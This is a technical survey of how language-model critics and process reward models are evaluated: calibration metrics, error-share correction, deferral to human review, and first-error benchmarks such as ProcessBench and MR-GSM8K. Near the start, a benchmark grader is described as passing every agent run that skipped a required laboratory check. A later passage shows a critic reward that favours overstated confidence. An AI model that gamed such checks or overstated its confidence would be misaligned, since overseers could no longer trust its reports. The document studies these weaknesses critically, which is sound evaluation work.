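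Carefully inserted bugs can avoid obvious signs that they were inserted. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), judges with more than five years of Python experience looked at a mix of natural and inserted bugs, and the study found no evidence that they could reliably tell them apart. But bugs that look equally natural may still differ in how hard they are to find, and only a comparison of recall like Mahmud's can test that.

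Inserted errors are most useful for exposing blind spots. In the clinical study, a majority vote of the critics caught 87% of the inserted faults, but it is unknown how well that figure carries over to natural faults. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the inserted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Even with only 38 cases, the Wilson interval puts the grader's recall on this fault below about 10%. The nine natural cases that the step checker flagged were of the same kind. In each, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

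## Can a critic's confidence be believed?

A critic's confidence usually can't be taken at face value. Most of the critics in recent measurements reported more confidence than their accuracy justified, and confidence scores that are reliable on one set of answers can become unreliable when the task or the proportion of answers with errors changes. The scores become useful once someone has checked them against labelled answers like those the critic will judge.

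A critic's confidence can refer to its verdict or to the answer. If a critic is 80% confident in its verdict, it assigns an 80% probability to an error when it flags the answer and 20% when it accepts the answer. The probability of error is easier to work with because it puts both verdicts on one scale.

### Where the figure comes from

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ways to get a confidence from a language model. The simplest is to ask for a percentage along with the verdict. Another is to ask for the verdict ten times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of the majority verdict. The third uses the scores (logits) that the model computes for each possible next word. If a is the score for "accept" and f the score for "flag", then

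probability of error = e^f / (e^a + e^f)

The step scores of a process reward model (PRM) are a fourth source.

Some models fail to state a usable number when asked for their confidence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 critics for the probability that an answer was correct, and one critic gave no readable number in up to 21% of cases. They recorded these cases as 50%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models' confidence in their own multiple-choice answers, also keeps unusable responses in the data, because dropping them would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions.

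Agreement among ten verdicts can only be measured in steps of 10%, and it shows how consistent the critic is, not whether it is right. The models that Jin and colleagues tested tended to repeat their mistakes, so ten identical verdicts may all be wrong. Token probabilities have a similar problem if the critic writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion before the critic gives its verdict.

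### Calibration and ranking

A critic is calibrated if 30% of the answers it gives a 30% probability of error are wrong, and likewise for every other probability. It ranks well if it tends to give wrong answers a higher probability of error than correct ones. AUROC measures this ranking and depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by stated probability and averages the gaps:

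ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average stated probability − share actually wrong|

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose a critic judges 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and uses only three probabilities.

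| Stated probability of error | Answers | Actually wrong | Observed share | Gap | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2 points | 23.6 |
| 30% | 120 | 24 | 20% | 10 points | 20.4 |
| 90% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 25 points | 23.2 |

The ECE is 0.80 × 2 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.08 × 25 = 4.8 points, and the Brier score is 67.2/1,000 = 0.067. A quick check that doesn't require the groups is to compare the critic's average stated probability, 14.8%, with the share of answers that are wrong, 10%. Afrin and Shihab show that calibration error is at least as large as this difference. Here the error equals the difference because the critic overstates the risk in every group.

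The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a critic gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 70%. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for someone who states 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%, where lower is better. Accuracy is not proper, because stating 51% or 100% gives the same verdict and therefore the same accuracy. Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened), is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

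A proper score measures both calibration and informativeness, which is how well the critic separates risky answers from safe ones. Replacing the three stated probabilities with the observed shares of 3%, 20% and 65% would lower the Brier score from 0.067 to 0.061. The remaining 0.061 comes from answers that were given the same probability but had different outcomes, and only a more informative critic could reduce it.

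ECE is unreliable in small groups. If a calibrated critic gives each of ten answers a 10% probability of error, the observed share of errors will differ from 10% by 7 percentage points on average, by chance alone. High probabilities of error are often rare, so the groups that matter most to a reviewer tend to be the smallest.

### What imbalance hides

Suppose a critic gives every answer a 10% probability of error, and 10% of the answers are wrong. Its calibration error is zero, but it doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones, so any threshold flags either every answer or none. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibration measures that group predictions fall to zero for any model that always returns the average of the dataset.

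| | Critic with three probabilities | 10% for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 4.8 points | 0 |
| Brier score, all answers | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| Brier score, wrong answers | 0.339 | 0.810 |
| Brier score, correct answers | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Average stated probability, wrong answers | 55% | 10% |
| Average stated probability, correct answers | 10% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.50 |

ECE ranks the critic whose confidence carries no information about individual answers higher, while the overall Brier score ranks the other one higher. But the Brier score also depends on the error share. A constant forecast at the true error share scores error share × (1 − error share), which is 0.25 when half the answers are wrong, 0.09 at 10% and 0.048 at 5%. A Brier score of 0.06 is therefore better than the constant forecast's at a 10% error share, but worse at 5%. Reports should give the constant forecast's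 score for comparison.

The class scores show where the errors in confidence lie, but they have to be read together, because a critic could get a perfect Brier score on wrong answers by giving every answer a 100% probability of error. Calibration in the strict sense doesn't apply within these classes, since every answer in the "wrong" class is wrong. We instead split the data by the critic's verdict and check calibration in each group.

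The strict critic from the running example gets 84.5% of its verdicts right. If it stated 84.5% confidence in each one, its overall calibration error would be zero. But only 80 of its 215 flags are right (37%), compared with 765 of its 785 acceptances (97%). It would therefore be 47 points overconfident when it flags and 13 points underconfident when it accepts. Averaged over all verdicts, the absolute gap would be 20 points.

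### How confident are language-model critics?

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The models had to choose the better response and state their confidence. The table shows six of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
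| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 0.13 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 0.71 |

Ten of the 14 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by giving 50% confidence every time. Most of the error came from overconfidence, with models such as GPT-4o giving 90% to 100% confidence for verdicts that were right far less often. No method of measuring confidence was consistently best. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 points for stated confidence, 47 for repeated verdicts and 45 for token probabilities, while Mistral-Nemo's was 74, 69 and 65 in the same order.

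The most extreme figures should be read with caution. Guessing between two responses should be right half the time, so Mistral-Nemo's 20% accuracy suggests that the scoring also counted something other than wrong choices as failures. In a two-way choice, confidence based on token probabilities can't fall below 50%, so 20% accuracy guarantees a gap of at least 30 points between confidence and accuracy.

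These results also can't be split into acceptances and flags, because every pair contains one correct and one wrong response. Afrin and Shihab gave critics one answer at a time, which is closer to a critic's usual task. Eight small critics, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, had an average Brier score of 0.414, and four somewhat larger ones averaged 0.299. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, scored 0.232, barely better than stating 50% every time. These scores pool correct and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the critics' confidence was too high on acceptances or on flags.

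### When the error share changes

A probability that is calibrated on a balanced test set will be too high when errors are rarer in use. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with a given score is wrong depends on the error share and on how common that score is in each class. In terms of odds,

odds of error = [error share / (1 − error share)] × [frequency of the score among wrong answers / frequency among correct answers]

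If the frequencies within each class stay the same, only the first factor changes. We can therefore correct the odds without knowing the frequencies:

new odds = old odds × [new error share / (1 − new error share)] / [old error share / (1 − old error share)]

A probability of 80% means odds of 4. On a test set where half the answers are wrong, the old factor is 1. At an error share of 5%, the new factor is 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so the new odds are 4/19 and the probability is 4/23, or about 17%.

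| Calibrated at a 50% error share | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 31% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% | 32% |
| 95% | 68% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% | 84% |

A user who takes the original 80% at face value expects four out of five such answers to be wrong, but only about one in six is. When 5% of answers are wrong, an answer is more likely wrong than right only if the critic's original confidence is above 95%.

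The correction fails if the distribution of scores within a class changes. Zhou and colleagues found that critics are less likely to notice the errors stronger generators make, so wrong answers from those generators should get fewer high scores. Suppose a score of 80% became half as common among wrong answers and stayed equally common among correct ones. At a 5% error share, the odds of an error would then be 2/19, and the true probability would be 9.5% instead of 17%.

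Afrin and Shihab tested the correction on artificial and natural changes. In the artificial test, they changed the share of correct answers and kept the scores within each class fixed. The Brier score fell from 0.233 to 0.173 when they adjusted with the known shares, and to 0.214 when they estimated the new share from unlabelled scores.

For the natural test, Afrin and Shihab moved each critic's confidence from one task to another, among eight that included mathematics, code, reading comprehension and summarization. The version that estimates the share of correct answers gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidence did in 49% of transfers. The score increased by 0.023 on average, with an interval that includes zero. They conclude that moving to another task changes more than the share of correct answers. Sample size may also have contributed, since the method had only 16 unlabelled scores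 from each new task.

The share of correct answers can stay the same when calibration fails, so it is not a reliable warning sign either. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a critic gives each answer either a 25% or a 75% chance of being correct, using the two figures equally often. Both figures are accurate on the original task. On a new task, 75% of the answers given 25% are correct, and 25% of those given 75% are. The distribution of scores and the share of correct answers (half) are the same on both tasks, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 50 points. Detecting the change requires labels from the new task.

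Having labelled answers from the new task matters more than using a sophisticated correction. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number T, chosen on labelled answers. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task, temperature scaling lowered the eight small critics' Brier score by 0.171 on average and did harm in 9% of transfers. Platt scaling also shifts the log-odds by a constant. When fitted to the old task, it lowered the score by only 0.052 on average and did harm in 34% of transfers. Each task had only 40 answers, so these averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose uncorrected figures were better, Platt scaling raised the Brier score by 0.052 when fitted to the old task and lowered it by 0.052 when fitted to the new one.

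### PRM scores and the chance of success

A PRM's score, read as a probability, could be the chance that the step is correct or the chance that the generator will reach the right final answer from there. These can differ because a weak generator may take a correct first step and then fail, while a strong one may make a mistake and later correct it. In the cosine problem from *PROCESSBENCH*, subtracting 360° was correct, but the solution went wrong at the next step. A score of 95% for the subtraction would have been reasonable as the chance that the step was correct, even if the generator had only a 40% chance of finishing correctly.

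Park and colleagues tested PRM scores as predictions of eventual success. For each problem, a generator wrote eight solutions, then eight continuations from every intermediate point in each solution. The researchers treated the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the true chance of success, but this share is a noisy estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the share has a standard error of about 18 points, so even a perfect predictor would have a Brier score of about 0.03 at such points.

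The main PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was tested with six generators on two test sets. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems similar to those used to fit the correction, while the harder AIME set has 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 examinations. The PRM tended to overestimate success, especially on AIME. Before correction, ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME. After correction, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 on MATH500 and was below 0.10 on AIME. The table also shows the average calibration error (ACE), which gives every group the same weight, however few predictions it contains.

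| Test set and generator | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | ACE before | ACE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.184 |
| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| AIME, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.492 | 0.131 |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.227 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 0.399 |
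| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.126 |

The largest improvements on AIME are partly due to class imbalance. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the problems in a single attempt, so a model that always predicts failure would have almost no calibration error. For Llama-3.1-8B, which solves 2.7%, ECE fell to 0.078 but ACE fell only to 0.399. This suggests that the corrected PRM is right about the many hopeless attempts but still far off in the less common groups, which probably include the promising ones.

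Temperature scaling helped when a PRM overestimated nearly everything, as with the weakest generator, but it generally failed on AIME. One reason is that it divides the log-odds by a positive number, which never moves a probability across 50%, so a score of 90% stays above 50% even if the real chance of success is 5%. Park and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed success rate of its group. Like temperature scaling, these methods use only the score, so if a 90% on an easy problem is accurate and a 90% on a hard one is far too high, they can't correct the second without making the first too low.

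Their own method retrains a small part of the PRM, so the correction can depend on the problem and the steps so far. It uses quantile regression, which predicts chosen points in the range of plausible success rates, here the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For a percentile β, written as a fraction, the training loss is

β × (amount by which the prediction is too low) + (1 − β) × (amount by which it is too high)

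Only one of the two amounts is above zero for any given prediction. At β = 0.1, predicting 20 points too high gives nine times the loss of predicting 20 points too low. The loss is lowest when about 10% of the true success rates fall below the prediction, so the prediction is a cautious estimate.

Caution matters when the prediction decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

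attempts = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A generator with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt needs two attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, while one with a 5% chance needs 90. On MATH500, with a limit of 64 attempts per problem, R1-Llama-8B got 67% right when the uncorrected PRM set the number of attempts, which was about one per problem. With the corrected PRM, it got 80% right using 34% of the attempts allowed, close to the 82% it got by making all 64 attempts on every problem.

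*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces quantile regression with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For single numbers, it matches the values of the two distributions in order, from lowest to highest, which produces every percentile at once. Quantile regression fits its percentiles separately, so the predicted 90th can end up below the 50th. Optimal transport prevents this and lets users request any percentile without retraining.

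With the Qwen PRM, the new method reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. The MATH500 figures include problems used for training, so the AIME results are the better test. The quantile regression model also differs from Park and colleagues' model, because Ma and colleagues fitted a single layer to the PRM's stored internal states, whereas Park and colleagues retrained parts of the PRM. The two papers also report different ECEs before correction for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, 0.51 in the earlier paper and 0.77 in the later one, although both use the same PRM and Ma and colleagues report using the earlier paper's data.

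Optimal transport also made results worse in some cases. On AIME, it raised the Brier score of a different PRM, Math-Shepherd, by 52% on average. Ma and colleagues explain that their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks attempts. Math-Shepherd also had less error to correct, with an uncorrected ECE of 0.22 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. Its training labels came from repeated continuations, so it learned to predict something close to eventual success, which may be why it was better calibrated before correction.

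### Rewarding a critic for its confidence

Another approach is to train the critic to state better confidence figures. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter critic to check whether a source document supports a claim. The critic returns a verdict, a confidence, its reasoning and, for an unsupported claim, the type of error and a suggested fix. One part of its reinforcement learning reward adds 0.15 × confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 × confidence when the verdict is wrong.

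This reward does not encourage honest figures. If a verdict has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

confidence × (0.15p − 0.10 × (1 − p)) = confidence × (0.25p − 0.10)

The best choice is 100% confidence whenever p is above 40%, and zero otherwise. With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a critic that maximizes this reward would claim complete certainty every time. A reward of 1 − (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, would be highest on average when the confidence equals p. Yuan and colleagues justify the uneven weights by saying confident mistakes are especially harmful, but under their weights a confident mistake loses less than a confident success gains.

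Training raised the critic's F1 from 64.9% to 69.0% but left it too ready to reject claims. Error recall rose from 61.5% to 74.6%, while acceptance recall fell from 68.2% to 64.1%, so the critic rejected more than a third of the supported claims. The paper attributes this bias to the diagnosis reward in one place and to the confidence reward in another. The published formulas suggest that the diagnosis reward is responsible, since the confidence reward treats both verdicts alike. A critic earns 30% of the diagnosis reward for wrongly rejecting a supported claim and none for wrongly accepting an unsupported one. If the reasoning scores are equal, the combined reward favours rejection once the probability of an error passes about 46% to 48%, depending on the confidence. This small shift from 50% explains the direction of the bias but may not account for all of it.

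The training target matters as well as the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) considers models that state confidence in their own answers. Using the success rate on each question as the target would teach a model which questions are hard, but all answers to one question would get the same confidence. The paper therefore mixes the two kinds of information:

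target = λ × success rate on the question + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is correct, 0 if not)

If a model solves a question 60% of the time and λ is 0.5, the target confidence is 80% for its correct answers and 30% for its wrong ones, which still averages 60% across all its answers. A critic used for best-of-N sampling also needs to distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question.

### Passing uncertain verdicts to a person

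A critic can abstain when it is unsure and leave the answer to a person or a more expensive critic. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) gives this use as a main reason to want calibrated confidence. Coverage is the share of answers the critic decides by itself. The error rate among those decisions should fall as coverage falls, and a report should show how quickly.

The critic with three probabilities, for example, accepts answers it gives a probability of 5% or 30% and rejects those it gives 90%. The table shows what happens if a person instead judges the answers in one or both of the less certain groups.

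| Passed to a person | Coverage | Error rate of the critic's own verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.6% | 48 | 28 |
| The 80 answers at 90% | 92% | 5.2% | 48 | 0 |
| The 120 answers at 30% | 88% | 5.9% | 24 | 28 |
| Both groups | 80% | 3.0% | 24 | 0 |

The critic is 70% sure of its verdicts on the 120 answers at 30% and 90% sure of its rejections, so its stated confidence suggests that a person should check those 120 first. In fact, 80% of those acceptances are right, but only 65% of the rejections are. Having a person check the rejections instead therefore gives a lower error rate with less work, though it catches none of the errors the critic accepted. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so the two need separate columns.

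In the table, recalibration would change which answers the person sees first. Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing correction leaves the error rate at each level of coverage unchanged when the critic keeps the answers with the highest scores. If the critic instead keeps answers with very high or very low probabilities, the correction can change their order.

The cost rule for setting thresholds extends to reviews. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed error costs c, and a review costs h and always gives the right verdict. Reviewing an answer with probability p of being wrong is then the cheapest option when

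h / c < p < 1 − h

With c = 5 and h = 0.3, the critic should accept answers whose probability of error is below 6%, reject those above 70% and send the rest to a person. Using the critic's stated probabilities, only the 120 answers at 30% go to a person, and the total loss is 184 units, compared with 268 without any review. Recalibration lowers the 90% group to 65%, so those answers also go to a person and the total loss falls to 180. A change in the share of wrong answers can have a larger effect. An answer with an 80% probability of error on a balanced test set would be rejected, but if only 5% of answers are wrong, that probability falls to 17% and the answer should go to a person.

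When the acceptance threshold is fixed in advance, recalibrating a critic's confidence can also improve its Brier score while making its decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab had critics accept an answer when their confidence that it was correct reached 50%, and otherwise abstain for a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted to other tasks cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, compared with 0.5 for always abstaining.

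Tian and colleagues propose a single number for this purpose, the TH-Score, which is calculated from the verdicts in chosen ranges of very high or very low confidence:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy in those ranges − 0.5) − 1) × share of verdicts in those ranges

The score rewards both accuracy and coverage, so critics can differ greatly in both and still score almost the same. One example is a critic that is 90% accurate on 30% of the answers and another that is 70% accurate on 67% of them. On 1,000 answers, the first would make 30 unreviewed mistakes and the second about 200. A table of error rates at several levels of coverage lets users choose between the two critics.

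Abstention can't catch the mistakes a critic makes with full confidence. In the example, 24 of the 100 wrong answers are in the 5% group, and they remain even when a person reviews everything else. Finding out how many there are requires labeling a random sample of the answers the critic was sure about.

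## How is finding the first wrong step scored?

If a critic only gives a verdict of "wrong", someone else still has to find the mistake. Localization benchmarks therefore also require a step number, and most of them require the number of the first wrong step. The critic usually gets credit only if it names the exact step that the annotators marked.

### Why the first error?

Suppose four friends buy one $12 ticket each, get $6 off the total and split the bill equally. A generator works out each friend's share in three steps, numbered from 0:

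- Step 0: The tickets cost 4 × 12 = 48 dollars.
- Step 1: After the discount, the friends pay 48 − 6 = 44 dollars.
- Step 2: Each friend pays 44 / 4 = 11 dollars.

Step 1 is wrong because 48 − 6 is 42. Step 2 is harder to label because its division is correct but starts from the wrong total. Each friend should pay $10.50. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether step 2 is right, but they would still agree that step 1 is the first error. Zheng and colleagues built *PROCESSBENCH* around the first error for this reason.

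Labeling every step requires a rule for the steps after the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts them all as wrong, which would include the correct division above, but acknowledges that this may not match real reasoning.

Annotators also need a standard for what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and missing justifications as errors. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) told annotators to look for the step where the solution leaves the path to the correct answer, and to ignore redundant steps. A step that skips a needed justification but leads to the right answer could therefore be an error on the first benchmark but not the second.

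The first error may also come before the first step that looks wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of reasoning about a boy with diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, steps 3 and 4 sound plausible, and step 5 mentions beta cells that produce furosemide, which is a drug. A critic that checked the steps in order marked step 5 as the first error. The paper's method, which also checks whether each step can support the next, marked step 2. On the short GSM8K solutions in *PROCESSBENCH*, the method changed F1 by only −0.2 to +1.1 points compared with checking in order. On the longest chains in a synthetic addition task, it scored 56.5%, compared with 46.6% for checking in order.

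Generators also sometimes correct themselves. If the ticket solution continued with "48 − 6 is actually 42, so each friend pays $10.50", its first error would still be step 1, even though the final answer is right. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize many PRMs for ignoring such repairs and treating everything after the first error as invalid.

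### The solutions in ProcessBench

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the 3,400 solutions, which answer problems from four public test sets. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets, and avoided drawing mostly on the weakest or strongest models. Because the models broke their solutions into steps of very different lengths, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, divided the text again into logically complete steps.

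The expert annotators could consult a reference solution. The researchers removed the roughly 30% of solutions on which too few annotators agreed, as well as the rare ones in which the annotators found no error but the final answer was wrong.

Even the solutions that remained were often hard to judge. The first three annotators agreed on 96% of the sound GSM8K solutions but on only 48% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels on the olympiad problems may still be wrong and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed especially difficult problems.

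| Subset | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions | Flawed share of those with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 193 | 207 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 406 | 594 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 661 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 241 | 759 | 51.8% |

### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Of the 1,700 solutions with a correct final answer, 521 (31%) contain a wrong step. If solutions were labeled by final answer alone, all 521 would count as correct. A critic that judged the reasoning perfectly would then accept only 241 of the 500 "correct" Omni-MATH solutions, for an apparent acceptance recall of 48%. On GSM8K, the same critic's apparent recall would be 96.5%. Final-answer labels are therefore a reasonable shortcut for grade-school problems but can't be used to test critics of olympiad reasoning.

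The exact percentages apply to solutions written by open models from 2024 or earlier, and only to those on which the annotators agreed. The trend with difficulty is more general, since it held for every generator in the study. No generator had a notably higher rate than the others.

Final-answer labels also affect training. Some PRMs learn from whether a solution, or a continuation from a given step, reaches the right answer, so a flawed step that happens to lead there gets a good label. Gan and colleagues trained one model on final-answer labels alone and another on human step labels. The first model did worse on *PROCESSBENCH*, scoring 37.6 against 56.6, but better at picking the best of several solutions, with an average accuracy of 73.9% against 69.1%. The training sets contained different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model can be good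 at picking solutions that end correctly and poor at finding where incorrect ones go wrong.

### ProcessBench's F1

The benchmark's score combines acceptance recall on the sound solutions with first-error accuracy, the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names exactly the right step. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × first-error accuracy × acceptance recall / (first-error accuracy + acceptance recall)

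Unlike ordinary F1, the *PROCESSBENCH* version takes one rate from each class, so changing the share of solutions with errors doesn't affect it if the two rates stay the same. Balanced accuracy has this property too, but it gives full credit for a flag that points to the wrong step. It also uses the ordinary average, which lets a high rate make up for a low one, while the harmonic mean used in *PROCESSBENCH* is never more than twice the lower rate.

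Suppose the strict critic from the running example names the right step for three quarters of the errors it flags. Its error recall is 80%, so its first-error accuracy is 60%. With an acceptance recall of 85%, its *PROCESSBENCH* F1 is 70.3% at any error share. Its balanced accuracy, which ignores the location, is 82.5%.

The next table shows five critics that Zheng and colleagues tested on GSM8K. The last column is the share of solutions on which the critic would give exactly the right output if nine in ten solutions were sound.

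| Critic | First-error accuracy | Acceptance recall | F1 | Ordinary average | Plain accuracy, 90% sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.7% | 100.0% | 14.3 | 53.9% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 6.2% | 10.9 | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 79.2 | 80.6% | 89.1% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 93.2 | 93.4% | 97.0% |

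Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted every sound solution but located only 16 of 207 errors. Plain accuracy would still rank it above GPT-4o, which located 145. Llama-3.1-8B located 92 errors but rejected 181 of the 193 sound solutions. Both models have a lower F1 than a critic that accepts or rejects each solution by coin toss and, when it rejects one, picks one of five steps at random. That critic would locate 10% of the errors and accept half of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 16.7.

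Two critics can have almost the same F1 but make different kinds of mistakes, so someone choosing between them needs both of the rates that F1 combines. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o had an F1 of 51.4, with a first-error accuracy of 45.8% and an acceptance recall of 58.4%. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels had an F1 of 50.7, with rates of 35.7% and 87.3%. GPT-4o located the first error more often, but it rejected 42% of the sound solutions, compared with 13% for the PRM.

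A critic's score also depends on how many outputs are used per solution. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight outputs for the open language models but used a single output for GPT-4o and o1-mini. This put QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, ahead of GPT-4o in the main results, with an average F1 of 71.5 against 61.9. With one output per solution, QwQ's average falls to 49.1.

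### MR-GSM8K and the MR-Score

*MR-GSM8K* also requires the critic to explain the error. It contains 2,999 solutions, all generated by MetaMath-7B, of which 1,571 are flawed. The problems are original GSM8K questions, versions that ask for a program, and reversed versions that give the answer and ask for one of the inputs. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor settled their disagreements.

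Zeng and colleagues combine three results in the MR-Score:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × first-error accuracy + w₃ × reason accuracy

The Matthews correlation (MCC) scores the verdicts. Reason accuracy is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic both identifies the first wrong step and explains the error correctly. The paper says only that the weights were chosen empirically, but weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published scores.

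WizardMath-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, accepted 99.3% of the sound solutions and flagged 0.5% of the flawed ones. These recalls add up to slightly less than 100%, so the correlation is slightly negative, at about −0.01, and the formula raises it to zero. The model's first-error accuracy and reason accuracy were both 0.3%, which gives

MR-Score = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 0.24%

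The published figure is 0.2, and balanced accuracy for the same verdicts would be 49.9%. Zeng and colleagues explain that WizardMath seemed overfitted to the format of GSM8K answers and couldn't follow the evaluation instructions. They chose the Matthews correlation because many of their critics accepted or rejected nearly everything, which gives a score close to zero.

In a run with three worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99.0% of the sound solutions and flagged 8.1% of the flawed ones. Its Youden's J was 0.07, but its Matthews correlation was 0.17, because the correlation rises when a critic gives nearly every solution the same verdict.

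The larger weakness of the MR-Score is that it penalizes false alarms only lightly. They lower only the correlation term, which has a weight of 0.2, because the other two terms are calculated only on flawed solutions. Phi-3, a small model, rejected 89% of the sound solutions and still scored higher than the much larger Qwen1.5-72B. The *PROCESSBENCH* formula would rank Qwen1.5-72B higher.

| Critic | Acceptance recall | First-error accuracy | Reason accuracy | MR-Score | F1 by the *PROCESSBENCH* formula |
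|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 11.3% | 32.9% | 18.0% | 22.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7% | 19.1% | 13.5% | 20.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 | 57.3 |

Reason accuracy shows whether the critic understood the error or just guessed the step, but someone has to grade the explanations. Zeng and colleagues compared grading by human experts with grading by GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with the experts 82% of the time but tended to accept too many explanations. It accepted 732 of GPT-4's explanations, while the experts accepted 677. These extra acceptances raised GPT-4's MR-Score from 49.5 to 51.2.

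### Scoring every step

Some benchmarks test whether a critic can find every wrong step as well as the first. *GPRM* (2026) describes one of these, PRMBench. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tests both tasks, using problems that combine text and images. GPT-4o inserted the errors into correct solutions. MPBench scores step judgments with the macro-F1 described earlier, which is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong steps.

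| Critic | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 55.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 74.4 |

Most models scored much higher on finding all errors than on finding the first error, but random scores also get 50.0 on finding all errors and only 9.1 on finding the first. Xu and colleagues suggest that finding all errors may be the more effective way to use the models, though GPT-4o is 42 points above chance on the first error and only 24 points above chance on all errors. InternVL2.5-38B has the highest first-error score of the 12 models tested but is far below chance on finding all errors, so a score on one task can't be used in place of a score on the other.

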